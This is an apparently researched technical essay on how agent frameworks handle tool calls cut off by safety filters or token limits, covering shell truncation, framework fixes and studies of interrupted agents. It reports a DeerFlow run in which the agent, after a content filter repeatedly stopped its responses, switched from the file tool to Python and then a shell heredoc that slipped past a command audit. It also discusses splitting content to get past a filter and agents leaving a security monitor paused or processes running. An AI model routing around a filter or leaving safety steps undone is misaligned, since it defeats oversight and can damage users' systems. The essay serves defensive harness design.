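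mina86 and dkg (2020), in *O_MAYEXEC*, discuss a cut that turns `rm -rf /tmp/my-temp-file` into `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything. The version of `rm` on most Linux systems now refuses to delete `/` without an extra option. It does not refuse `/tmp`, which is what the command names if the cut comes three characters later. File paths resemble the WHERE clause in this respect, since each further part narrows the target.

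If the input ends inside a quoted string, Bash reports an error and doesn't run the unfinished command. The original Bourne shell, however, let the end of the file close quoted strings and several other constructs. It did this so often that Ramey (2021), in *Unclosed quotes on heredoc mode*, believes it was deliberate.

One of those constructs, the here-document or heredoc, is still a risk. It is a block of text inside a script that ends when a chosen word, often `EOF`, appears on a line of its own. Agents often use heredocs to write files. If the closing word is missing, Bash prints a warning and uses the text it has. Ramey says dash, ksh93, zsh and FreeBSD's shell also accept an unfinished heredoc. Robert Elz, another participant in the discussion, calls this a bug and says it should produce an error. Ramey defends it because older shells behaved the same way and people may depend on it.

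The session clean-up could still run after a cut-off if the agent sends the SQL deletion to PostgreSQL in a heredoc. If the text stops after `expired = true`, Bash ends the heredoc there, and PostgreSQL runs the query as if it were complete. The only sign of trouble is a warning from Bash.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from coding agents on Windows and found that software between the harness and the shell can also shorten a command. One component of Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters. All 11 cut Bash calls that ran failed with an error. The older Windows shell cmd.exe, by contrast, ends a command at its first line break. When the researchers passed 31 multi-line commands through it the way the harness Qwen Code does, 30 ran as an empty program.

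Eleven calls are too few to estimate a rate. The commands were also very long, and cutting a very long command probably leaves a quote or block open. A short query has fewer places where a cut would cause an error. The cmd.exe result shows that a shell can accept nearly every fragment.

Docker, which packages software into containers, and Tailscale, which builds private networks, solved the problem by making their whole installation scripts a single command. They put the installation code into a function and call it on the last line. Defining a function changes nothing on the machine, so a script that stops before the last line has no effect. Windisch's *Wrap installer in a function* made this change for Docker so that the script would not start until the download was complete.

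nvm, a program that manages versions of the JavaScript runtime Node.js, uses a pair of curly braces around the script instead. Harband (2015), in *Add wrapping curly braces to ensure that the entire scripts are downloaded*, relies on the fact that Bash runs nothing inside the braces until it has read the closing one, and reports an error if it never arrives.

The last line of a script can also be cut partway. One recommended last line is `main "$@"`, where `"$@"` stands for the options the user gave (*The curl* (2026)). If the cut falls after `main`, the entire script runs without those options. nvm's closing brace and the function name in mina86 and dkg's version, an underscore, are each a single character, so neither can arrive in part.

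Homebrew, a package manager, has users run `/bin/bash -c "$(curl …)"`, which waits for `curl` to finish before starting Bash. Bash can still run a partial script, because if the connection fails, the command passes along whatever `curl` had received without checking whether `curl` succeeded. *Invocation Styles* is therefore wrong to state that this form eliminates the problem of partial downloads.

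### Languages that read the whole program first

Python parses an entire file before it runs the first line. A cut in the middle of a statement therefore usually prevents the whole program from running, including the earlier statements, which Bash would already have run. Python also puts a function's arguments in parentheses, so `delete_sessions(customer=42, expired=True)` is invalid until the closing parenthesis arrives.

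But Python isn't prefix-free either, because a cut between two statements leaves a shorter valid program. If an agent wrote the session clean-up as one Python script, a cut after the first statement would leave a valid program that only pauses the security job.

*Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes EAGER, a system that gives up some of Python's protection to save time. It runs each Python statement while the model is still writing the next, which shortened the total wait by up to 37.3% in runs without errors. The researchers argue that this is safe because a model never goes back to change a token, so a finished statement is final. The text is final, but if a filter stops the model ten lines later, the earlier statements have already run, much like the first lines of a piped shell script.

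EAGER also handles the prefix problem inside a program. A function definition can be valid after its first line and still have more lines to come. When the syntax doesn't show whether a statement has ended, the system waits for one more token before treating it as complete.

When a statement would start a process, change files or use the network, EAGER stops running ahead and executes the program serially. The researchers give standard Python libraries such as `os`, `subprocess` and `socket` as examples of what triggers this. A deletion through a separate database library might run early unless that library is also on the list.

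### Formats that reveal a cut

The simplest protection is to run a command only if it ends with a set marker. For SQL, this could be the semicolon. PostgreSQL doesn't always require one, so the harness would have to check for it. None of the eleven dangerous fragments of the deletion ends in a semicolon, so this rule would stop them all. However, it works only for one query at a time. In a script of several queries, each has its own semicolon, so the rule would miss a cut between two of them.

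A declared length or a checksum (a short value calculated from the text) makes a cut at any point detectable, but only if whoever calculates it has the complete text. If a filter cuts the model's output and the harness then computes a checksum, the checksum will match the fragment. Williams notes the same limit for the line feed, which is useful only if the sender had the complete value. A model could in principle state a command's length before writing it, but it would have to predict the length correctly.

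Lengths and checksums are therefore better suited to the path from the harness to the executor, where they would have caught the commands that Git Bash shortened. Yang and colleagues apply a stricter rule there, with a repair tool that either delivers a command as the model wrote it or refuses to run it. For downloads, *The curl* dismisses a checksum published on the same server as the script, because an attacker who can change one can change the other. That checksum still detects a download cut short by a broken connection.

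For tool calls, a required last field is easier to add. The developer adds a field after the query in the tool's schema, such as `"complete": true`, and the harness rejects any call without it. If a filter cuts off the query, a repairing parser can close the string and the object, but the field is still missing. The harness must check for the field after the repair. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes such a check, a "schema gate" that looks for required fields before a call runs and rechecks every repaired call.

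The field is useless if the repair step can fill it in or the harness supplies a default value. The model must also write it last. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so a developer should test whether the model follows the order in the schema.

Another option is to state the scope first and the action last. In Django, a Python framework for websites, the deletion would be `Session.objects.filter(expired=True, tenant_id=42).delete()`. If this is cut off anywhere before the final parenthesis, it either causes an error or selects rows without deleting them. Describing the rows first in a SQL WITH clause doesn't give the same protection, because the deletion still begins with `DELETE FROM sessions`. A command cut off right after that deletes every row in the table, whatever the WITH clause selected.

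Setting the scope outside the command is more reliable. PostgreSQL can restrict a connection to one customer's rows. If the harness sets that restriction to customer 42 before the agent starts, even `DELETE FROM sessions` removes only customer 42's sessions. Some of those would still be active, so the customer's staff would have to sign in again, but no other customer would be affected. The MySQL database has a "safe updates" mode that refuses a deletion unless it has a row limit or a condition on an indexed column. This mode stops the bare `DELETE FROM sessions` but may not stop the fragment ending in `expired = true`.

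An expected row count can catch a query that is complete but wrong, which the checks for completeness cannot. The agent first counts customer 42's expired sessions and finds, say, 310. It then sends the deletion query with that number in a separate field after it, which also serves as the required last field. If the database reports 48,000 deleted rows, the harness cancels the deletion, which it can do while the database transaction containing it is still open. A few more sessions may expire between the count and the deletion, so the query should use a fixed cut-off time, or the harness should tolerate a small difference.

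## What have agent frameworks done with cut-off tool calls?

A harness will run very few cut-off commands if it checks the stop signal before acting and parses arguments strictly. In 2025 and 2026, developers of several agent frameworks found that their software skipped one or both checks. Their bug reports and code changes show what happened to half-written tool calls in real use.

### A news digest that kept breaking off

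In May 2026, a user asked DeerFlow, ByteDance's open-source agent framework, to compile the past week's political and economic news. The model was kimi-k2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A bug report reconstructs the run from the framework's database DeerFlow's *[runtime] Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026).

The agent ran several web searches and began writing its report to a file. The provider then repeatedly returned responses with both the stop signal `content_filter` and a call to `write_file` or the shell. DeerFlow ran the calls anyway. The files all ended at about the same place, in a line about President Trump's visit to China that broke off after the word "and".

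The agent checked the size of the file and got 2,596 bytes, which is around a thousand characters of Chinese. That is far too short for an ordinary token limit, so the stop signal was probably right and the filter was reacting to the content. (The bug report does not identify what triggered it. It may have been a rule about political content, not about danger.)

The agent then looked for other ways to write the file. DeerFlow's command audit blocked a Python script. A shell command with a heredoc was cut off before the heredoc's closing word, but it passed the audit, and the shell ran it with a warning about the missing word. Bash's maintainer defends running such commands for the sake of old scripts. The only damage was one more short file, and the run ended when someone sent a cancel request.

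The trace contains no sign that the model received any message about the filter. Its only evidence of a problem was a file that was too short, and the usual fix for that is to write the file again.

### The cause and the repair

DeerFlow had no general policy for stop signals and ran any tool calls a response contained. This works as long as every response is complete, but when a filter cuts a response off, a tool call in it shows only that the model had started writing one. Arguments that stop mid-sentence are not valid JSON, so some component between the model and the tool must have closed the open string, though the bug report does not identify it.

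Five days later, DeerFlow's *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly* (2026) presented the repair, pull request 3035. It adds a check between the model's response and the execution of tools. If the response has a safety stop signal and also contains tool calls, the check does the following:

- It removes all the tool calls, including the copies in the provider's raw data, so that the conversation doesn't contain a call with no result.
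- It keeps the text the model has already written and adds an explanation for the user.
- It logs the stop signal and the names of the suppressed tools, but not their arguments, which may contain the filtered content.

Removing all the tool calls in a cut-off response is better than removing only the incomplete one. If the session clean-up is cut off after a complete pause call and half of the deletion call, DeerFlow now drops both, so the security job keeps running.

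The bug report also explains why DeerFlow needed a separate check. Its handler for tool errors acts too late, when the tool is already running. Its loop detector responds only to the repeated attempts, not to their cause, and the agent in this run changed its method between attempts, which makes a loop harder to recognise.

By default, the repair recognises the signals of OpenAI-compatible services, Anthropic and Gemini, but the operator has to add GLM's `sensitive`. The setting for this replaces the default list, so an operator who enters only the GLM value switches off the other checks. The check is also optional, and DeerFlow's documentation page *Middlewares* lists it as active "if enabled".

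Some filters never produce a stop signal. A user had reported in April that DeerFlow kept failing with an error 422 and the message "output new_sensitive" (DeerFlow's *unprocessable_entity_error* (2026)). The wording suggests a filter on the model's output. Such an error leaves the harness with no fragment to run, but it still ends the agent's turn, and the new check doesn't handle it.

The repair doesn't cover length limits either. DeerFlow's *[Stability][BUG-003] Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of tokens while trying to write a large web page. In the log, two model calls each produced exactly 8,192 tokens of output, while the input grew from 29,324 tokens to 46,564. That increase of 17,240 is slightly more than twice 8,192, which would fit the report's explanation that a failed write can return the attempted file to the conversation,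 which then holds the text twice. If every attempt added as much, ten attempts would use about 1.07 million input tokens. DeerFlow has since added a component for responses that hit the limit, but according to its documentation, it only records them.

### Vercel's fix

Vercel's AI SDK had a similar fault. By default, the SDK runs tools automatically when the model calls them, according to its *Tool Calling* page. In March, Vercel (2026) stopped some of the SDK's connectors from accepting tool calls before the end of the stream. But according to issue 19063 in the project's tracker, the SDK could still run a tool automatically when the response containing the call had ended in an unsafe state.

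Version 7.0.70 of Vercel's SDK, released in August 2026, addresses this. The one relevant line in the release note, *ai@7.0.70*, says that the SDK now prevents automatic execution "when a model call ends with an unsafe finish reason". The note doesn't list the unsafe reasons. They must include a filter's stop for the fix to be useful, and they probably include a length limit. It is less clear whether they include `other`, the SDK's value for anything it can't classify.

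GitLab's *Draft*, from October 2025, proposed a narrower rule that makes a tool call fail if the response reached its token limit, because the model did not finish a valid response. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes an optional setting for developers who use Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents. The setting treats every response with the signal `content_filter` as an error, even if the response contains partial text.

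### Stop signals that were wrong

All of these fixes depend on a correct stop signal, and several services and libraries have reported a wrong one.

According to Cloudflare's *workers-ai-provider@3.0.4*, the company's connector for the AI SDK reported `stop`, the signal for a normal ending, for every streamed response, even after a length limit or an error. It also reported `stop` when the model had called a tool, so the SDK didn't detect the tool request and conversations with several tool calls failed. Cloudflare fixed this in January 2026.

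The Cloudflare case may help explain DeerFlow's original design. If some services report `stop` for a valid tool call, a framework that runs tools only after `tool_calls` will fail to run some valid calls. Checking the response itself for tool calls avoids that problem, but it also ignores any signal that a filter cut the response off.

The AI SDK can produce a stop signal when the provider has sent none. *fix* (ethanndickson, 2026) traced this in mux, a program that runs coding agents. The SDK sets the finish reason to `other` before a response begins. If the connection closes early, the SDK reports that initial value as though the response had finished. mux had a safeguard for streams with no stop signal, but it never worked because the SDK always supplied one.

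The repair took three attempts. An AI code reviewer objected to the first version because other providers might use `other` for a genuine ending. ethanndickson then moved the fix into the OpenAI connector, where it had no effect because the SDK recreated the same false signal one layer up. The final version checks a second field, which contains the provider's raw value. In the OpenAI and Anthropic connectors, a genuine `other` always comes with a raw value such as `compaction`. If the raw value is missing, mux now treats the response as interrupted and allows a retry.

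ethanndickson had not checked the connectors for other providers, and argued that a mistake would cost one unnecessary retry at worst. For a chat that is a fair price. An agent that has already sent an email might send it twice.

### Four checks in Qwen Code

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, wrote incomplete files to disk with no warning, according to sundapeng (2026) in *fix*. This happened because some services, including Alibaba's own DashScope, reported `stop` when a token limit had cut off the response, and a parser then repaired the broken JSON by closing it. In other cases, the arguments failed validation, but the error message didn't mention the limit, so the model kept sending the same oversized call.

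The project merged sundapeng's change on March 2, 2026. It added four steps to the path of a tool call:

1. The parser checks whether the raw JSON still has an open bracket or string, whatever stop signal the service reports.
2. If the JSON is incomplete and the service reported `stop`, Qwen Code changes the signal to `length`.
3. When the signal is a length limit, Qwen Code marks every waiting tool call in the response as truncated.
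4. The scheduler rejects truncated calls that write or edit files, and tells the model about the truncation. For other tools, it adds this explanation only if their arguments fail validation.

The bracket check is the most useful of these because it examines the text itself and doesn't rely on the service to report the cutoff accurately. It has to run before any repair, since repairing the JSON closes the open brackets it looks for.

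The steps were designed for length limits and work less well when a filter cuts off a call. According to sundapeng, Qwen Code corrects only a false `stop` and marks calls as truncated only after a length limit. If a service correctly reports `content_filter` with half an edit, neither step applies, and the repaired edit could still go through. If the service reports `stop` instead, Qwen Code rejects the edit but attributes the cut to a length limit. The model then tries again in smaller pieces and probably triggers the same filter.

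sundapeng limited the change to services that use OpenAI's format. In Anthropic's format, a closing event marks the end of each tool call, so a truncated call would never reach the scheduler. That reasoning fails with Anthropic's server-side fallback, which sends a closing event for a half-written call too.

### BitFun's repairs

BitFun, another agent program, took the opposite approach to files. In May 2026 the project merged a change that saves the partial file when the token limit cuts off a write (nonoqing (2026), in *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_tokens*). Before that, when its research agent reached the limit while writing a file, the arguments were invalid JSON, so the agent started again and reached the same limit.

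BitFun now closes the open string and brackets and writes the file. It starts the tool's result with a warning that the agent should continue with another call and not rewrite the whole file. BitFun doesn't invent missing values, so the call fails if the text stops after a comma or a colon, where the next name or value should come.

BitFun does this only for tools that write whole files or notebooks. Other tool calls, including shell commands and edits, still fail, but the error message now names the token limit. nonoqing considers it unsafe to run part of a shell command or to search for only part of the passage an edit is meant to replace. A shortened passage might match text elsewhere in the file.

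### A file, a shell command and a payment

The two policies give opposite results for three kinds of cut-off call. The table assumes that a token limit caused the cut, which is the case both policies were meant to handle, and that a developer has added a payment tool.

| Cut-off call | Qwen Code | BitFun |
|---|---|---|
| File write | Rejects it | Saves the partial file with a warning |
| Shell command | Runs it if the repaired arguments are valid | Refuses it |
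| Payment | Runs it if the repaired arguments are valid | Refuses it |

For a long report, BitFun's policy requires less rewriting, because the agent keeps what it has written and adds the rest, whereas Qwen Code's agent has to write the text again in pieces. But the partial file is only safe if nothing reads it before the agent finishes. If the file is a list of rules for the security job in the session clean-up, the job could miss some attacks until the agent adds the remaining rules. The partial file could also have replaced a complete older version.

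BitFun's policy is riskier when a filter causes the cut-off, because recovery depends on another response from the model, and the filter may well stop that one too. This happened to the DeerFlow agent, which could not complete a partly written file on disk.

BitFun is clearly right about shell commands. sundapeng justified the limited scope of Qwen Code's change by arguing that tools other than edits "fail safely at worst". That is true of `read_file`, which at worst reads the wrong file or returns an error. But a shell command can delete things, and the DeerFlow run shows that a shell may accept a fragment of a command. Under Qwen Code's policy, a cut-off session deletion in a heredoc could therefore still reach the database.

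The payment depends on the order of the fields. The AI SDK's documentation has an example in which the user asks the agent to send $1,500 to a contractor. The tool needs an amount and a recipient, and a person has to approve any payment above $1,000. Suppose the model writes the recipient first and the cut falls inside the amount:

`{"recipient": "contractor", "amount": 150`

Some models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so an amount of `1500` could be cut off after `150`. A parser that repairs incomplete calls would then add the closing brace, making the call valid, and the tool would send $150. Because that is below $1,000, nobody would have to approve it.

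If the model writes the amount first, the same kind of cut leaves out the recipient, and the schema check rejects the call. If the cut falls inside the recipient's name, the amount is still $1,500, so a person sees the request and may notice that the name is incomplete.

Qwen Code's policy would allow the $150 payment because a payment is not an edit. BitFun would reject it, but only because the tool is not on its list. Its repair function checks for a trailing comma or colon, which a shortened number does not have.

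Qwen Code and BitFun also handle new tools differently. Qwen Code lists the tools whose cut-off calls it will reject, so a cut-off call to a tool added later will run. BitFun repairs cut-off calls only for the tools on its list, and all others fail. BitFun's default is much safer for agents with access to money or databases, because a developer who forgets to classify a tool gets an error instead of an unwanted payment.

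### How often it happens

These sources show that the failure occurs, but not how often. DeerFlow's bug report documents one run. sundapeng and nonoqing describe failures in their own software without counting them. The tests added with the changes (607 lines in Qwen Code) deliberately feed the program truncated calls, so they show how the code handles truncation but don't measure how often it happens.

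The sources also report no serious incident. The worst documented results are incomplete files, failed calls and wasted tokens.

Bug reports probably undercount this problem. A retry loop is easy to notice because it costs money and never finishes, but a cut-off query that deletes too many rows returns a normal result, and whoever discovers the loss may never connect it with a filter. But several of the changes concern length limits, which are likely to interrupt long file writes far more often than filters do.

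DeerFlow's new check logs each safety stop that came with tool calls. An operator could count these stops and divide by the total number of responses with tool calls to find how often this happens.

### When to accept a tool call

Taken together, the repairs amount to one rule. A harness should run a tool call only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The stream ended normally, with a final signal from the provider itself.
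2. The harness knows the stop signal, and the signal permits tool calls.
3. The raw arguments are complete before any repair.
4. The arguments satisfy the tool's schema.

No single change described here enforces the whole rule. mux's fix covers the end of the stream, and DeerFlow and Vercel check the stop signal. Qwen Code checks for incomplete arguments but acts on the result only for edits.

Schema checks are already common, and they can catch a cut that everything else has missed. Vapi, which provides voice agents, investigated a customer's failed tool call in *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*. The model was producing speech and a call with nine arguments in one turn, and it reached a 250-token limit before the call's closing brace. The fragment became an empty object, `{}`, which the customer's server rejected.

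The server could do this because it expected arguments. If all of a tool's arguments are optional, `{}` is a valid call. For example, a tool that deletes expired sessions and takes an optional customer number would, on receiving `{}`, delete the expired sessions of every customer. Developers can prevent this by requiring every field that narrows an action.

Under this rule, the harness must wait for the end of the response, so it can't save time by starting tools early. It will also reject good calls from services that report the wrong signal, as Cloudflare's connector did. After testing such a service, a developer can make an exception for it and accept `stop` when the raw arguments are complete.

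With that exception, the harness can no longer detect a cut between two tool calls, because only a correct stop signal would have revealed it.

### Stopping the retry loop

Rejecting a cut-off tool call prevents it from running, but the model may send the same call again, so the rejection message has to give the reason. When the cause is a length limit, Qwen Code and BitFun sensibly advise the model to write the content in smaller parts or continue where the last part ended.

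After a filter cuts off a tool call, that advice encourages the agent to keep trying. The agent might even split the content until each part passes, which would defeat a filter that had correctly blocked it. DeerFlow instead ends the turn with a message to the user, who can rephrase the request or ask for less. This breaks the loop but also stops the task, which is a poor outcome if the agent is working overnight with nobody there to read the message.

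Repeated attempts can also put the provider account at risk. According to DeerFlow's post on the repair, providers may restrict or suspend accounts that keep violating their policies. OpenAI's measures range from warnings to deactivation, and Google's go up to closing the account. An agent that retries a filtered command fifty times may look like a persistent attacker, even if the original stop was a false alarm, and a suspension would affect every agent on the account.

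A harness should therefore count filter stops separately from other failures and allow very few of them. It should count them across the whole task rather than per tool, because the DeerFlow agent moved from the file tool to Python and then to the shell.

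## What is left when an agent is stopped halfway through a task?

Rejecting incomplete commands doesn't help when a filter stops the agent between two complete ones. If the session clean-up stops after the deletion, both tool calls have returned success, but the security job is still paused. The step to resume it existed only in the agent's plan.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes judging such cases by whether the remaining effects fit together, regardless of what each call returned. In its example, an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip makes two bookings that both succeed but together exceed the budget. Stopping an agent halfway can do similar damage by leaving the traveller with a flight but no hotel. A monitor that checks calls one at a time would miss both problems.

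### What stays behind

The leftovers differ in how they come to an end, and in whether anyone notices them first.

| What remains | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A protection switched off | The security job stays paused | Someone turns it back on |
| Linked records out of step | The traveller has a flight but no hotel | Someone completes or cancels the booking |
| A lock still held | An unfinished database transaction keeps other programs from changing the same rows | The connection closes, or a timeout ends the transaction |
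| A secret left exposed | A decrypted backup stays on a shared disk | Someone deletes the file, though others may have copied it |
| A process still running | A test program keeps using the processor | The program finishes, or someone stops it |

A held lock is a nuisance, but people find it quickly because other programs start to hang. A paused monitor is much harder to spot because a working monitor also sends no alerts when nothing is wrong.

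An agent stopped halfway through a task can leave secrets exposed by a step the task required. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two invented examples. In one, an agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file to restore missing invoices. It has to delete the file afterwards, because a later job under the same account could read it. In the other, the agent switches on a debugging tool inside a billing program. If the tool stays on, a later program on the same machine can use it to run code inside the billing program and read private records. Both tasks are safe if the agent finishes or is stopped before the risky step, but a stop between that step and the cleanup leaves the data exposed.

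Stopping the model's text doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds that scheduled actions and work delegated to other agents also remain, and concludes that a shutdown has to rely on records the agent can't alter.

Coding agents already leave such processes behind when a user interrupts their work. OpenAI changed its coding agent Codex so that interrupting a turn no longer ends the terminals running in the background, according to *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*. Ending them now takes a separate command. The change makes sense for a user who only wants to correct an instruction and keep the test server running. But a harness that uses the same interrupt when a filter stops the agent would also have to send the separate command. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user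 of the code editor Cursor reports finding several test processes still running at high load after closing the editor.

### Why Java removed Thread.stop

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents. A Java program can run several threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side and share data. Java's `Thread.stop` function let one thread stop another at almost any point. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why this was "inherently unsafe".

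Suppose a thread moves $100 from one account to another. The program has an invariant, a condition that holds whenever no change is under way, that the two balances add up to the same total as before. The total is $100 short between the subtraction and the addition, so the thread first takes a lock that stops other threads from accessing either account.

Java's `Thread.stop` made the dying thread release all its locks, wherever it was in its work. If it was moving $100 between two accounts and died between the subtraction and the addition, other threads could then read and use accounts from which $100 had vanished. OpenJDK calls such data "damaged". The thread died silently, and the damage could show up hours or days later.

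Keeping the locks does not solve the problem either. A thread paused with `Thread.suspend` kept its locks, so every thread that needed them had to wait until someone resumed the paused thread. Oracle's *JDK 1.1 for Solaris Developer's Guide* lists `Thread.suspend` as deprecated too, meaning programmers should no longer use it.

Could the program have caught the stop and repaired the data? OpenJDK considers this impractical for two reasons, and both apply to agents:

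- A stop could come almost anywhere, so the programmer would have to study every piece of locked code and work out a repair for each point. The session clean-up has only three points between commands. But an agent usually chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list the points in advance.
- A second stop could arrive during the repair. An agent that tries to turn the security job back on has to write about the security job again, which may trigger the same filter.

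An agent is worse off than a Java thread in one respect, because it usually holds no lock across its steps. Other programs can therefore access the system while the security job is paused, even when nothing goes wrong. The pause normally lasts a few seconds, but if the agent is stopped before it restarts the job, the pause lasts indefinitely.

Java's developers deprecated `Thread.stop` in 1998. Java 20 changed it to only raise an error, and Java 26 removed it, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*. The recommended replacement is for one thread to request a stop by setting a variable, which the other thread checks regularly so that it can finish in an orderly way. This works only if the second thread cooperates, and a safety filter exists partly for cases in which the model might not cooperate.

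### Agents that leave safety steps undone

Feng and colleagues studied how often coding agents omit a step that safety requires, which they call an *obligation*. They distinguish this from taking a forbidden action, such as sending a secret key to an outsider. Their first study used SusVibes, a benchmark of real software tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is safe. They used a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to review the record of each unsafe run and label the cause as a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation, or both.

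Of the GLM-5.3 runs, 56.92% had an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% had a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the shares were 45.60% and 33.52%. The two categories overlap. Only 80.77% of the GLM-5.3 runs were unsafe, so at least 6% must have had both labels.

These agents stopped on their own, without a filter interrupting them. The percentages cover only runs that passed the functional tests, since SusVibes can't test the safety of code that doesn't work. A run that a filter cut off midway would usually fail those tests, so the study leaves out the runs that would be most useful for understanding filters. Many of the omissions are also more like missing features than leftovers from unfinished work. In one run, the agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup program but no check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login kept working.

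Applying this to filter cuts is therefore an inference. If agents forget safety steps this often when they are allowed to finish, an agent cut off without warning is unlikely to do better with the steps it has left. But an early stop may come before the agent has done anything that requires a later safety step.

A second model could read the record of a stopped run and list what is missing. Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench to measure how well models do this. They ran agents based on four models through 1,000 sampled tasks and kept 5,684 valid runs. GPT-5.6-Sol then selected and labelled candidates, and two experienced engineers checked them. The final set has 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations, averaging 2.83 per run, and 120 runs with none.

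Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 did best and found 48.97% of the obligations. It also reported an omission in about a fifth of the runs that had none. No existing model produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with omissions. Models trained as safety guards found at most 5.60% of the obligations. ObligationGuard, a guard that the researchers trained for this purpose, found 57.52%.

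Obligations also get harder to find as a run gets longer. Across five models, the share found fell from 42.82% when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation to 25.48% when more than sixteen did. A reviewing model can therefore easily miss a security job that an agent paused early in a long overnight run.

Reminders help an agent that can still act. In a test on 186 SusVibes tasks, Qwen3.8-27B received ObligationGuard's list when it first tried to finish. The share of tasks with code that was both working and safe rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, while the share with working code barely changed. An agent stopped by a filter never reaches the point where it would get this reminder, so the list would have to go to a person or another model.

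### Recoveries that add to the damage

Someone usually restarts an interrupted task, and the restart can do more harm than the interruption. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured this on recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps for shopping, mail and payments. One block of code might add an item to the cart, create an address and place an order. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

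In the 13,988 runs studied, 1,897 failed blocks had at least one write call (a call that changes data) before the line that failed. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the same writes again. These repeated writes don't prove harm, because some writes may not have worked the first time, and others are safe to repeat.

To find out what really changed, the researchers drew 100 cases at random from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 and 2026. They replayed each run from its recorded code and saved the database before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. In 145 of the 200 cases, the first two copies differed, which showed that the block had changed the database before it failed. Comparing the later copies with the task showed whether the agent's recovery had made a change that the task didn't allow.

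The outcome was clear in 143 of the 145 cases. The recovery did harm in 30 of them (21%), and in all 30 the harm was still there at the end. Older models had a higher rate than newer ones (18 of 61, against 12 of 82) and make up most of the full set of cases. Weighting the sample to match the full set gives an estimate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, for example by creating the same address again. Four destroyed something that existed before the failed block, typically by emptying a shopping cart the user had already filled. The other six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

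The last ten matter because the obvious safeguard, a rule that looks for repeated calls right after the failure, doesn't catch them. In a test on all 51 harmful recoveries in the sample, including those where the snapshots had not confirmed a partial change, the rule caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of the total. The idempotency keys described in the next section also target repeats.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Nearly all the confirmed cases (136 of 145) come from the shopping app, because the database copies covered the other apps poorly. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026. Two language models first labelled the 200 cases and agreed on whether there was harm in 169 of them. One researcher then reviewed every case labelled harmful. Some of the wrong purchases might have been ordinary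 planning errors that would have happened without any failure.

Ordinary code errors caused all these interruptions, so the 24.6% doesn't measure how often filter cuts leave damage. That rate could be lower, because a stop between two complete commands leaves less doubt about what has run than a crash inside a block of code. It could also be higher, because the model that continues after a filter's stop may have neither an error message nor the full history. The AppWorld agents had both when they tried again, and roughly a quarter of them still left damage.

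### When the interruption comes with an explanation

Users interrupt agents too, and they normally say why. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents cope with three kinds of message in the middle of a task:

- An *addition* supplies a requirement that was missing from the first request.
- A *revision* corrects a mistake in the request.
- A *retraction* withdraws a condition.

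The researchers adapted 165 tasks on test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and tested six models from 2025 on them. They ran each task without interruption to count the actions it took, then replayed it and sent the message 60% of the way through. They left the agent's conversation and the website as they were at that point.

After an addition, most of the successes came within ten actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks by then and 55% after thirty actions. After a revision, it passed 50% within about fifteen actions. Most models almost never reached the corrected goal if they weren't told of the change. Retractions made less difference and mainly let the agents finish sooner.

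In a further test, the users spread the missing information over up to three messages of mixed kinds. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The single-addition column comes from the first test and is approximate.

| Model | One addition, within 30 actions | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 5.45 | 21.21 | 36.36 | 41.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 4.24 | 15.15 | 33.33 | 41.21 |
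| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 5.45 | 19.39 | 33.33 | 38.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 4.85 | 12.12 | 21.21 | 20.61 |
| Qwen3 | 26 | 4.24 | 11.52 | 18.79 | 23.64 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 | 3.03 | 11.52 | 12.73 | 13.94 |

Each message gave the agent information it needed, so the rise from left to right doesn't mean that interruptions are good for agents. DeepSeek's slight drop at the third message suggests that updates can also interfere with each other.

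The agents mostly kept their earlier work. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, although the models wrote more text. In at most five of the 165 tasks, an addition made an agent fail where its uninterrupted run had succeeded.

An agent can understand the message and still fail to act on it correctly. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university on a map site when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, then reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and had the site recalculate the route. The leftover text in the form is also partial state, and an agent has to look at the page to find it.

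A filter's stop is harder to recover from than any of these interruptions, because it gives the agent no new information about the task and the developer may then have to remove the conversation history that these agents relied on. Newer models would presumably score higher, but they still couldn't read history that had been removed.

### Resetting the conversation against remembering the work

After a refusal, Anthropic requires developers to reset the conversation, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the filter or by clearing the history entirely. The company's sample code empties the whole list of messages. Anthropic's instructions don't mention actions that the agent has already taken.

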